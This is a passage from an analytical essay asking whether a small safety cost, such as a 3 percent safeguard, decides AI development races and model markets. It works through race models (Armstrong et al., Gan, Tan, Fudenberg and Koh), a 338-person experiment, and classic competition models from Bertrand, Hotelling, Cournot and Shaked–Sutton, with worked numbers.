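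Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, a step that would need help from governments. Finally, those governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

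Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei asks for coordination only on the others. He apparently thinks a developer can bear a small safety cost alone but not a year's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he calls the race to the bottom "very real" but also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If he is right about that, none of those sacrifices was decisive. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how large they were.

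Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit for everyone would suit Anthropic because it would make the leader harder to overtake, so Amodei is not a neutral witness. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that an agreement among American companies would not be enough.

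Small delays might matter more as AI speeds up research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. In the model, a rival that follows the leader's path one month later is about 1 percent of the scale behind at the start and 25 percent behind when the leader finishes, though it still finishes only a month later. Whether that month is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it. The month is worth nearly everything if the leader can use it to stop others from finishing, but only a month of higher prices if all the leader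 can do is charge more until the rival arrives.

### How teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of such a race, on which many later ones build. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is

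c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. In equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and an equally safe rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting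 safety when gain and loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which the first team to build AI wins, and skimping on safety makes a team faster. When teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds a rival winning, and μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With three teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the safety level is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

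If every team knows all the capabilities, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To beat a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is at least e, and always wins the race. In this version, the only effect of competition is to limit the leader's precautions.

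Full precautions cost exactly one point of score, so μ shows how widely capabilities vary compared with the cost of safety. A small safety cost corresponds to a large μ. For three teams with e = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Cost of full precautions, as a share of the range of capabilities | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
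|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 33% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 3% | 0% | 0.02% | 4% |

So the model in "Racing to the Precipice" gives little support to the claim about small safety costs unless the competitors are unusually close. The 4 percent in the bottom right corner comes entirely from races in which the gap between the top two is smaller than the cost of full precautions. In those races, even a cost that is small in absolute terms creates risk. If full precautions require four weeks and e = 1, a leader who is six months ahead takes all of them, but a leader who is two weeks ahead takes only half, and the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster.

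Enmity matters just as much. At e = 0.5 the two-week lead is already enough for full precautions, because the second team would rather see the leader succeed than run the risks of overtaking it. The assumption that each half of the precautions removes the same amount of risk is also pessimistic. If a developer could remove 90 percent of the danger in the first two weeks, skipping the rest would leave a much smaller risk.

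Extra teams make a disaster more likely when no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, or when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capabilities, and these vary widely, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capabilities. A team that knows how close its rival is can tell how much safety it has to give up.

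### When a tiny lead is enough

In some races, a one-day lead can decide the winner. Suppose two companies each need 100 weeks of work, at $1 million a week, to win a $250 million prize that goes only to the first to finish. They work at the same fixed speed, and one started a day earlier. That company will certainly finish, because the prize is worth more than the work it has left. The other would spend $100 million and get nothing, so it does best to give up immediately.

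Economists call this preemption. Drew Fudenberg and co-authors studied it in a 1983 paper, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) credits with introducing multistage patent races. They also studied leapfrogging, in which a company that is behind overtakes the leader. If the company in the example had a 45 percent chance of overtaking through a lucky discovery, its expected prize would be $112.5 million for $100 million of work, and it would stay in the race. A tiny lead makes the follower give up only if both companies can see who is ahead and luck is unlikely to reverse the order.

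Preemption, in which a follower gives up after falling behind, does not always make a race less safe. A developer that expects it will skip precautions at the start, when a few days could decide who leads. Once the follower has given up, the leader can take its time, as long as it doesn't become so slow that the follower would return. The danger lasts longer when the competitors stay close enough that each still hopes to win.

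Most real races lie between pure luck and certain victory for whoever is slightly ahead. A common formula for this, which Fudenberg and Koh trace to work by Gordon Tullock in 1980, gives a developer that puts in effort x against a rival's effort y a chance of winning of

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r describes how reliably the greater effort wins. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r grows the side with slightly more effort becomes almost certain to win. Suppose a safeguard takes 3 percent of a developer's effort, so that x is 0.97 and y is 1. The developer's chance of winning is 49 percent at r = 1, 42 percent at r = 10, and under 5 percent at r = 100.

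| r | 1 percent less effort | 3 percent less effort | 10 percent less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 49.2% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 4.5% | under 0.01% |

This is the formula for market shares from the selection argument, with r in place of the number of quarters. A single race with r = 20 harms the careful developer as much as five years of a 3 percent quarterly disadvantage, leaving it with a 35 percent chance of winning.

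Nobody knows r for AI. Estimating it would take many finished races between developers whose efforts are known, and no race to the kind of AI that Amodei worries about has finished. The leading companies use similar methods and more computing improves models fairly predictably, which suggests a high value, but chance discoveries, failed training runs and researchers who change employers suggest a lower one. An r of 100 seems hard to believe in a field with so much luck, though that is only a judgement. The claim that small safety costs are decisive in the race requires an r at least in the dozens.

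### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan's model is the most detailed attempt in 2026 to put numbers on racing. Three identical developers divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research, and each chooses what share to spend on capabilities. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Half of that gain is divided according to when each developer arrives. Racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took these two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group that Lifland writes for, rather than deriving them from the model. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody to maximize the developers' joint gain, Gan calculates that the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent.

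His numbers show why no developer slows down alone. If all three took one month longer, the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly danger rates) would fall by 0.083, and one developer's share of that reduction is about 0.028. A developer that slows down alone loses 0.0025 because its reward comes a month later, and about 0.025 because its part of the prize shrinks. The benefit and loss are almost equal, so it stays at its racing speed. Under a common rule, all three wait together and their parts of the prize don't change. The month's delay then reduces the hazard by 0.083 for a loss of only 0.0025, so it makes sense to keep slowing down for a long time.

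Gan also asks how much of the gap in catastrophe risk comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the harm it causes. The answer depends on which he removes first. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap. The average over both orders is 65 percent, so removing the contest second must close less than 40 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when he does it first and 44 percent on average, which implies about 19 percent when he does it second. The order matters so much because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to any gain from speed, so the prize has less influence on its choices once it counts all the danger.

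None of this measures the effect of a small safety cost. Gan chose how sensitive the prize is to delay, rather than estimating it, so that developers in the model would spend half their computing on capability research, as he assumed they do. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no sensitivity fits that assumption. The model also fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing, so its developers never decide whether to keep a safeguard.

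In the model, four times as much research computing only doubles the pace, so a developer that gives up 3 percent of it finishes about five days late. With Gan's fitted sensitivity, each month of delay multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 0.93. Five days would reduce its expected share of the prize from 33.3 to 33.0 percent, and giving up 10 percent of its research computing would reduce it to about 32.3 percent. A race can therefore end in catastrophe three times out of four without any small delay being decisive. The developers hurry because they lose slightly more from each further month of delay than they gain from their part of its benefit. These rough figures depend on all of Gan's assumptions, and five days would matter more in a race where the prize was more sensitive to delay.

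### Does the danger hold developers back?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would not slow down even if the possible disaster were very bad. Suppose the first company to deploy a very powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the first company wins a prize worth 100 and the second gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first is better by 80, and it would still be better by 80 if each company stood to lose 10,000. Tan calls the situations in which companies deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

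The size of the catastrophe cancels out because the chance of one is the same whoever wins, but a safeguard is meant to change that chance. Suppose a safeguard takes 3 percent of the careful company's effort and lowers the risk from 20 to 10 percent if that company wins. Without the safeguard, the company wins half the time and its average result is −160. With the safeguard and r = 10, it wins 42 percent of the time and its average result improves to −119. At r = 100 the result with the safeguard is −191, so the company would drop it. The break-even point is an r of about 43. If the catastrophe costs 10,000 instead, the company keeps the safeguard even at r = 100. A worse catastrophe therefore makes even a selfish company more careful, as long as its own care lowers the risk.

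Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar view using a model in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, but only while the more capable company is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but rises if both advance equally.

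If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and safety advances at half of top speed, then slowing down to keep pace with safety lets profits grow by 5 percent a year without danger. Both companies would prefer this to racing forever if racing carries a yearly disaster rate above 5 percent, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the same two companies, with the same profits and the same danger, could do either depending on what they expect of each other. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

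In this model, pausing reduces the danger when a company is clearly ahead, but not when it is level with a racing rival, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway. Slower safety research makes racing more likely, and so does secrecy. A company that can hide a new model for some time before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a tacit truce more attractive.

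*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, assumes instead that a company that stops can't start again, and that the danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger of continuing equals the gain from continuing alone. For example, if another month of work would raise a company's profits by 2 percent, the company continues while that month carries a 1 percent risk of disaster and stops when the risk reaches 2 percent. If the companies learn of a stop too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

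Stopping also depends on trust, because if each company thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, neither stops, even though both would prefer to if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of two leading developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

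Faster detection usually helps in *Racing to Ruin*, because a company that learns its rival has stopped can stop in return. At middling levels of trust, though, somewhat faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. In the race modeled by Armstrong and his colleagues, information increases the danger, because teams choose only once and use what they learn about each other's capabilities to decide how much safety to sacrifice. For a safeguard that takes a few days, information probably helps most if it lets rivals verify that a developer has kept the safeguard, and least if it shows them only how far ahead the developer is.

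### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further received 100 units of money, and a tie split the prize. A player who won or tied could still lose everything earned in the task to a setback. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

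The incentive to choose Unsafe even once was very strong. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round game turned a tie into a win and doubled the prize, at a risk of only 10 percent even in the most dangerous version. Unsafe also paid more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 when the opponent chose Safe, so some people may have chosen it for the immediate money rather than because of the race.

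Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included each player's first choice. Without that choice, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

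The opponent's last move was a much steadier predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this is an association, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The result fits the idea that one developer dropping a safeguard encourages the next to do the same. But every pair in the experiment was racing, so there is no comparison group without a rival. Unsafe was also 50 percent faster than Safe, whereas a company slowed 3 percent by a safeguard would move 0.97 steps for every step its rival took.

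## When a small cost difference decides a market in economic theory

A developer racing to build the next model usually also has to sell the current one. Economists have studied since the nineteenth century how buyers divide between sellers whose costs differ slightly. Depending on what their models assume about buyers and sellers, the same small cost can ruin a seller or make almost no difference.

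One example can illustrate all the theories in this section. Two developers sell access to a model, and each spends $6 to process a standard batch of requests. One adds a safeguard that raises its cost by $0.18 per batch, or 3 percent, and the other doesn't. The safeguard protects people other than the buyers, so buyers won't pay extra for it. The example fits the API market well and consumer chatbots partly, but it doesn't fit the race to build the next model.

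### Identical products

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described sellers who compete only on price. If two sellers offer identical models and either can serve the whole market, every buyer goes to whoever charges less. When each seller's cost is $6 per batch, they undercut each other until both charge $6 and neither makes a profit. If a safeguard raises one seller's cost to $6.18, that seller loses money at any lower price. The other seller can then charge a fraction of a cent less than $6.18, take every buyer and earn almost $0.18 per batch.

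Even a safeguard that cost one cent would drive away all of the careful seller's buyers. In this model, the size of the safety cost affects only how much the winner earns.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that tiny safety costs are unaffordable, but the careful seller loses no profit when it loses all its customers, because it wasn't making any. At a price of $6, neither seller could have paid for training its model out of sales. Such a market can last only if investors pay for the training or the sellers get their models for free. Companies that host the same open-weight model get it for free, and they are probably the closest match to Bertrand's sellers in the AI industry.

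### Buyers with different tastes

Most developers sell models that differ in style, tools and strengths, so some buyers will pay a little more for the one they prefer. The economist Harold Hotelling proposed a simple model of this in 1929. Applied here, the model has buyers spread evenly along a street of length 1, with the cheaper seller at the left end and the careful seller at the right. A buyer's position represents their taste. A buyer at distance x from the left end bears an inconvenience worth tx when choosing the cheaper seller and t(1 − x) when choosing the careful one. The number t, in dollars per batch, measures how much buyers mind getting the product they like less.

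Call the cheaper seller's price p₁ and the careful seller's price p₂. The buyer who is indifferent between them stands where p₁ + tx = p₂ + t(1 − x), so the cheaper seller's share is

x = 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/(2t)

A seller that raises its price by one cent earns a cent more on each batch it still sells, but loses a share of 0.01/(2t) of the market. It does best when the gain and the loss balance, which happens when its profit per batch equals 2t times its share. If Δc is the difference in cost, combining this rule for both sellers with the formula for x gives

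careful seller's share = 1/2 − Δc/(6t)

Its total profit, per batch sold in the whole market, is 2t times the square of its share.

| t | Price if neither seller has the safeguard | Careful seller's share | Its profit, without and with the safeguard | Cheaper seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $10.00 | 49.25% | $2.00, then $1.94 | $2.06 |
| $1 | $7.00 | 47% | $0.50, then $0.44 | $0.56 |
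| $0.20 | $6.20 | 35% | $0.10, then $0.05 | $0.17 |
| $0.10 | $6.10 | 20% | $0.05, then $0.01 | $0.13 |
| $0.06 | $6.06 | 0% | $0.03, then nothing | $0.12 |

The pricing formulas come from *Cost differentials and mixed strategy equilibria in a Hotelling model* (Matsumura and Matsushima, 2008). The paper measures inconvenience by the square of the distance, which gives the same result when the sellers are at opposite ends. It covers only cost differences up to t, so the last two rows extend its formulas to weaker tastes. Once the cost difference reaches 3t, the careful seller has no customers left. As t falls further, the cheaper seller's profit approaches $0.18, as in Bertrand's model.

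At t = $4, the careful seller loses little, partly because its rival raises its price too. The careful seller raises its price from $10 to $10.12 and absorbs the remaining 6 cents of its extra cost. The rival, facing a weaker competitor, raises its price to $10.06. A 3 percent difference in cost therefore leads to a price difference of only 0.6 percent.

The number t is also the profit per batch before anyone adds a safeguard, because *Hotelling duopoly with different valuations and a merger* (2015), a short worked exercise, gives the price with equal sellers as t + c, where c is the unit cost. Margins are therefore thin in both senses when buyers barely care which product they get, because their sellers then make almost no profit. The careful seller loses half its customers when the safety cost is one and a half times the profit t. A safety cost of $0.18 reaches this threshold when the profit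 is $0.12 on a price of $6.12, or about 2 percent. A 10 percent safety cost reaches it when the profit margin is about 6 percent. Developers that earn 40 percent over running costs, as in the top row, are far from either threshold.

Profits reliably indicate t only if sellers charge the price that maximizes their profit. A developer that sells below that price to win customers from its rivals may have a tiny profit margin even if its buyers are quite loyal.

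In the exercise, buyers can also value the two products differently. If they would pay Δv less for the careful seller's model, the same steps give that seller a share of 1/2 − (Δc + Δv)/(6t). A safeguard that makes the model worth 18 cents less to every buyer therefore reduces the careful seller's share as much as one that adds 18 cents to the running cost. If a safeguard adds 18 cents to the running cost but buyers would pay 18 cents more for the safer model, Δv is −0.18 and the careful seller keeps half the market. The formula expresses Millidge's argument from useful constraints and shows that the argument works only if buyers value the safeguard at its full cost or more.

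So far the sellers' positions on the street have been fixed. In Matsumura and Matsushima's full model, they choose what kind of product to make before they set prices. The careful seller always wants to be as different as possible, and the cheaper seller usually wants to be different too. At t = $4, the cheaper seller earns $2.06 by staying different. Copying the careful seller's product would win it the whole market but earn it only $0.18 per batch, so it stays different and the careful seller keeps some customers.

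When tastes are weak, the cheaper seller can earn more by copying its rival's product than by offering a different one. At t = $0.20, it earns $0.18 by copying and $0.169 by staying different. The careful seller still wants its product to differ, so no fixed choice of products is stable once the cost difference exceeds about 0.8t. In the equilibrium Matsumura and Matsushima find, each seller picks one end of the street at random. Half the time the products coincide and the careful seller sells nothing, so its average share is 17.5 percent instead of 35. This matters for AI because developers copy each other's features, though a rival may not be able to copy everything that makes a model attractive.

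### Many products

Business buyers choose among dozens of models, and a street with two ends can't represent them. Economists who study such markets often use the logit model, in which each buyer's liking for each product includes a random part. If product i is worth v_i to an average buyer and costs p_i, its share is

s_i = exp((v_i − p_i)/μ) / Σ exp((v_j − p_j)/μ)

The sum covers all products, including product i, and μ measures how widely tastes vary. Its price elasticity, with other prices fixed, is

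(p_i/μ) × (1 − s_i)

A seller earns most when its profit per batch is μ/(1 − s_i). With two equal sellers this is 2μ, so μ = $2 gives the same profit per batch as t = $4 on Hotelling's street, and μ = $0.05 gives the same as t = $0.10. Substituting this rule into the elasticity formula shows that elasticity equals price divided by profit per batch. An elasticity of 17, at which a 3 percent price rise would drive away about half of a seller's business, would therefore normally go with a profit margin of about 6 percent.

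With more sellers in the market, the careful seller can lose buyers to more rivals. The next table shows the share of its original customers it keeps after it adds the $0.18 safeguard and all sellers adjust their prices.

| How much tastes vary | One rival | Nine rivals | A very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = $2 | 98.5% | 93% | 91% |
| μ = $0.05 | 51% | 3% | 3% |

When buyers' tastes vary a lot, adding more rivals raises the careful seller's loss from the safeguard from under 2 percent to about 9 percent at most. When tastes hardly vary, nine rivals are enough to make the safeguard ruinous. A single rival responds to the careful seller's higher cost by raising its own price, but nine rivals mostly compete with one another and leave their prices unchanged.

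These figures are probably too optimistic for some sellers because of a well-known weakness in the logit model. It assumes that buyers who leave a seller spread across the remaining products in proportion to those products' shares. If one of the nine rivals hosts the same open-weight model as the careful seller, many more buyers will leave, and most of them will go to that rival. Economists deal with this by grouping similar products together. For AI, the important question is then whether a developer's closest substitute is a near-copy of its model, however many different models are on sale.

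### Customers who would have to switch

A customer who already uses one model may stay with it even if a new customer would choose the other. Suppose a company expects to buy Q more batches and would have to spend S on rewriting prompts, testing and new contracts if it moved. If the two models are equally good, it should leave when

Q × (current price − rival's price) > S

If the careful seller charges $10.18 a batch and its rival charges $10, a customer that buys 100,000 batches a year would save $18,000 a year by switching. If switching cost $27,000, the customer would recover that in 18 months. A customer that buys 1,000 batches a year would save only $180 a year and has little reason to consider switching. Large customers are therefore the most likely to leave over a small safety cost, unless switching also costs them far more.

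*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the theory and evidence on such switching costs. Economists have estimated them at about 4 percent of the loan for Norwegian bank customers, and at $3.43 for households that change breakfast cereals, more than the price of any of the cereals. Neither estimate is directly about AI, but both suggest that a switching cost above 3 percent of the price would not be unusual.

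Their simplest model explains why sellers compete harder for new customers than for old ones. A customer buys twice, and the products are identical except that switching sellers between purchases costs the customer money. Suppose switching costs $1 per batch. If the careful seller wins the first sale, its rival can offer no less than $6 the second time, so the careful seller can charge just under $7 and earn $0.82. If the cheaper seller wins the first sale, it can charge just under $7.18 and earn $1.18. Either seller can therefore keep its existing customers at a profit. The careful seller would lose them only if its safeguard cost more than switching.

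Both sellers know how valuable a captured customer is and will sell the first batch at a loss to get one. The careful seller can charge as little as $5.36 for that batch and break even over the two purchases, while the cheaper seller can charge as little as $4.82. The difference is 54 cents, three times the safety cost of one batch. The cheaper seller therefore wins a new customer who compares only the first prices. It also wins one who plans ahead and knows that the careful seller will charge 18 cents less for the second batch, because buying both batches from the careful seller still costs 36 cents more, exactly the safety cost of two batches.

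Switching costs therefore protect a careful developer that already has many customers, but do little for one that is just starting out or whose market is mostly first-time buyers. They also give firms a reason to set low prices at first, even when long-run margins are not thin. Banks give presents to people who open an account, and an AI developer might sell below cost for the same reason.

The sellers in this example can charge old and new customers different prices. If each has to publish a single price, as API sellers usually do, the larger seller loses more from a price cut because it also gives the discount to existing customers who would have stayed anyway. It therefore tends to charge more, and smaller rivals win the new customers. In a model by Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer that the survey describes, this moves market shares back towards a long-run level after any disturbance, closing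 more than half of the gap each period. A careful seller with higher costs would end up with a smaller but stable share.

This contradicts the selection argument, in which the same disadvantage takes away more of the market every quarter. But Farrell and Klemperer describe an exception that fits AI well. If larger sellers have lower costs per unit, the leader may charge less than its rivals instead of more, and a small initial advantage can grow until one firm has the whole market. Network effects, where buyers want to use what others use, can have the same result because buyers then care more about joining the likely winner than about their own tastes. Whether the disadvantage from a lasting safety cost compounds or levels off therefore depends on whether size makes a developer complacent or lowers its unit costs.

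Sellers can exploit locked-in customers with poor quality as well as high prices. A developer whose customers can't easily leave risks losing fewer of them if it quietly removes a safeguard they wanted.

### Sellers short of computing

In Bertrand's model, the cheaper seller takes the whole market because it can serve every buyer. If buyers want 100 batches and the cheaper seller has chips for only 60, buyers of the other 40 must go to the careful seller or go without, so the careful seller can charge them well above $6.18. The cheaper seller then has no reason to charge as little as $6.17, because it would also sell out at a higher price.

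Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, show why a developer may choose not to buy more chips. In their model, two identical sellers decide how much capacity to build, see what the other has built, and then set prices. Each knows that extra capacity will lower the price of everything it sells, so both hold back. They end up selling the quantities that Cournot predicted in 1838 for sellers who choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. The result holds even if the cost of building capacity is small compared with the cost of running it, as long as it isn't zero.

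Cournot's formula also covers sellers with unequal costs, though the proof by Kreps and Scheinkman does not. Suppose the price starts at $18 and falls by $1 for each unit on the market, where a unit might be a million batches. With equal costs of $6, each seller sells 4 units at $10. With the safeguard, the careful seller sells 3.88 units and its rival 4.06, at a price of $10.06. The careful seller's share is 48.9 percent, and its profit falls by 6 percent. That is twice the fall in profit on Hotelling's street at the same price, but the careful seller would have to close only if no buyer were willing to pay more than $6.36.

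The cost of a safeguard that uses computing is also different when chips are scarce, because the developer has less to sell. Suppose each seller has enough chips for exactly 100 batches and could sell more. A safeguard that needs 3 percent more computing per batch reduces the careful seller's output to about 97 batches. It sells them at the same price as before, so it loses about 3 percent of its revenue, and the buyers it turns away can't switch to its rivals because they have no spare chips either.

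This protection lasts only as long as the shortage. Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, allow sellers to exceed their capacity by paying an extra cost for each unit, much as a developer might rent computing power from a cloud provider. Cournot's result still holds if the extra cost is higher than the Cournot price. If the cheaper seller could rent as much as it liked at almost its usual cost, it could also serve the careful seller's customers.

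### When buyers agree on which model is better

On Hotelling's street, buyers disagree about which product they prefer at equal prices. If they all agree, the products differ in quality, and a small difference can count for much more than 18 cents. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, assume that a buyer's satisfaction is the quality of the product multiplied by the money left after paying for it. If one model is better by a small fraction g, a buyer with y dollars will pay roughly

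g × (y − price)

more for it. Someone with $100 who could get the worse model for $10 would pay 89 cents extra for one that is 1 percent better. Someone with $12 would pay 2 cents extra. For the first buyer a quality difference of 0.2 percent already outweighs the entire safety cost, and for the second it would take a difference of about 10 percent.

Quality therefore matters more than price when the model's price is small compared with what depends on its answer. A law firm that pays a few dollars to have a contract checked would be foolish to save 18 cents by using a model that misses more errors. A company that sorts millions of routine messages may reasonably choose the cheaper model. In the law firm's part of the market, a developer can easily afford a safeguard that only costs money, but loses sales if the safeguard makes the model even slightly worse.

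Competition makes this more extreme. Suppose buyers' budgets are spread evenly from $16 to $36, and both models cost $6 to run. If the careful seller's safeguard costs no money but makes its model 1 percent worse, then under the formulas in Shaked and Sutton's paper, that seller gets 17 percent of buyers and its rival earns about 25 times as much profit. The careful seller's share would be the same if its model were only 0.1 percent worse, because the split depends on which model is better, not on how much better it is. The size of the difference does affect how much the sellers can charge.

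A larger quality difference would help the careful seller. If its model were 10 percent worse instead of 1 percent, it would still have 17 percent of buyers but earn 11 times the profit, because sellers of nearly equal products push each other's prices down to almost nothing. So a developer that has fallen slightly behind may do better to sell a clearly cheaper and simpler model than to keep selling one that is almost as good as its rival's.

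The careful seller may have the better model, and adding the $0.18 safety cost to the same formulas shows how much better it needs to be.

| Careful seller's lead in quality | Its share with equal costs | Its share with the $0.18 safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 23% |
| 1% | 83% | 53% |
| 2% | 83% | 68% |

A seller with a 1 percent lead can pay for the safeguard and still sell to most buyers, while a 0.3 percent lead is worth less than the safeguard costs. The results are this sensitive to the size of the lead partly because buyers in the example all have the same tastes. If their tastes differed even moderately, the shares would move much less, as they did at t = $4.

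In the same paper, Shaked and Sutton prove that no more than two products of different quality can survive if the richest buyer has less than four times as much as the poorest. The budgets above meet this condition after subtracting the $6 running cost, which leaves buyers with $10 to $30. The sellers of the two best models push their prices so low that nobody would buy the third-best model even at $6. If a safeguard moved a developer from second to third, the developer would therefore lose all its sales, however slight the loss of quality.

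*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) extends the idea to markets where better products cost more to make. If the cost rises only slowly with quality, all buyers would prefer the best product if every product sold at cost, and only a limited number of sellers can survive. Neither a larger market nor cheaper entry raises that limit. If the cost rises steeply, buyers with less money or easier tasks prefer a cheaper product, and the market behaves much more like Hotelling's street, with room for many sellers. AI developers sell small models at a fraction of the price of their largest ones. If customers spread across that range, a developer can lose first place on the hardest tasks and still have plenty of buyers.

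### What to look for in the AI market

Kreps and Scheinkman wrote that it is "witless to argue in the abstract" whether Bertrand or Cournot was right, because the answer depends on the details of the particular market. Those details also matter most to whether a 3 percent safety cost decides a market.

| Condition | What the models predict when it holds | What would show that it holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
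| Buyers hardly care which model they use | The careful seller loses half its customers at a profit margin of about 2 percent and all of them at about 1 percent | Comparable models sell for almost exactly what they cost to run, without introductory discounts, and a price change of 1 or 2 percent moves most customers |
| Many sellers offer nearly the same product | The careful seller keeps about 3 percent of its customers, compared with half against a single rival | Many companies host the same open-weight model, and the cheapest host gets most of the requests |
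| Moving costs less than it saves | Existing customers leave, the largest ones first | Businesses change models within days of a small price cut, or use software that does it automatically |
| Most customers are new | Lock-in protects few sales, and sellers bid below cost for newcomers | First-time buyers account for most of the growth in sales |
| Size lowers costs or attracts buyers | A small disadvantage grows instead of levelling off | The largest developer has the lowest running cost per token and keeps cutting prices faster than its rivals |
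| The cheaper seller has spare computing | It can serve the careful seller's customers as well | Developers have no usage limits or waiting lists and can rent chips at close to their normal cost |
| Buyers agree on which model is best, and a lot depends on its answers | A 1 percent loss of quality does more damage than a 3 percent rise in cost | Customers with quite different tasks all move to the same new model soon after its release, even at a higher price |
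| Buyers will not pay for the safeguard | The whole cost remains a disadvantage | Business customers choose the cheaper model when two differ only in a safeguard that protects outsiders |
| Rivals can leave the safeguard out | Only the careful seller bears the cost | No law or industry agreement requires it, or nobody checks |

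## Price cuts and profit margins in the model market, 2024 to 2026

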